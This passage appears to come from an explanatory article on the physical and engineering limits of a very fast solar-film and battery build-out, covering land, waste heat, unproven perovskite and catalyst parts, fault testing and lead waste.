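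Land eventually limits how much power these panels can produce. Covering all of it with them would produce about 6,000 TW, close to the 7,000 TW that Do the Math (2011) calculated for panels that turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity. That is only about 11 doublings from today's output. *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, describes waste heat as the hardest physical limit to engineer around on Earth. A thousand terawatts of new heat would add about 2 watts per square metre of the planet, roughly as much as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air. Solar panels would add less heat than reactors for the same output, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark film absorbs more of it than pale desert does.

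### Parts that nobody has proven

Binder's calculation allows for decades of engineering advances. It shows what known physics permits but leaves out the time needed to develop and test the parts.

The best perovskite cells of this type have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory. Binder assumes 25% for film made by the square mile, the top of the range he expects for finished panels. Perovskite breaks down in damp air, so a moisture barrier a thousandth of a millimetre thick on each face of the film would have to last a year outdoors. One catalyst in the batteries would also have to last a year, or 8,760 hours, but has worked for only hundreds. A simpler catalyst would avoid that problem and lower the share of energy the batteries return from 55% to about 50%.

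Testing for faults is harder when the amount of equipment doubles every 16 days. If the film has a fault that shows only after two months, the area of panels will have grown more than thirteenfold by the time the first ones fail. Engineers can speed up ageing with heat, moisture and strong light, but a careful builder would still want some panels to spend a year outdoors before covering a state with them. A builder in a hurry could make several designs at once, so that a fault in one would not stop everything.

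Old film would also become a waste problem. Enough panels to double American electricity output would contain about 30,000 tonnes of lead, spread thinly over the fields in a water-soluble form. Collecting and recycling the film every year would keep the lead out of the soil and recover the iodine and caesium, but Binder's energy figures do not include the energy needed to do this.
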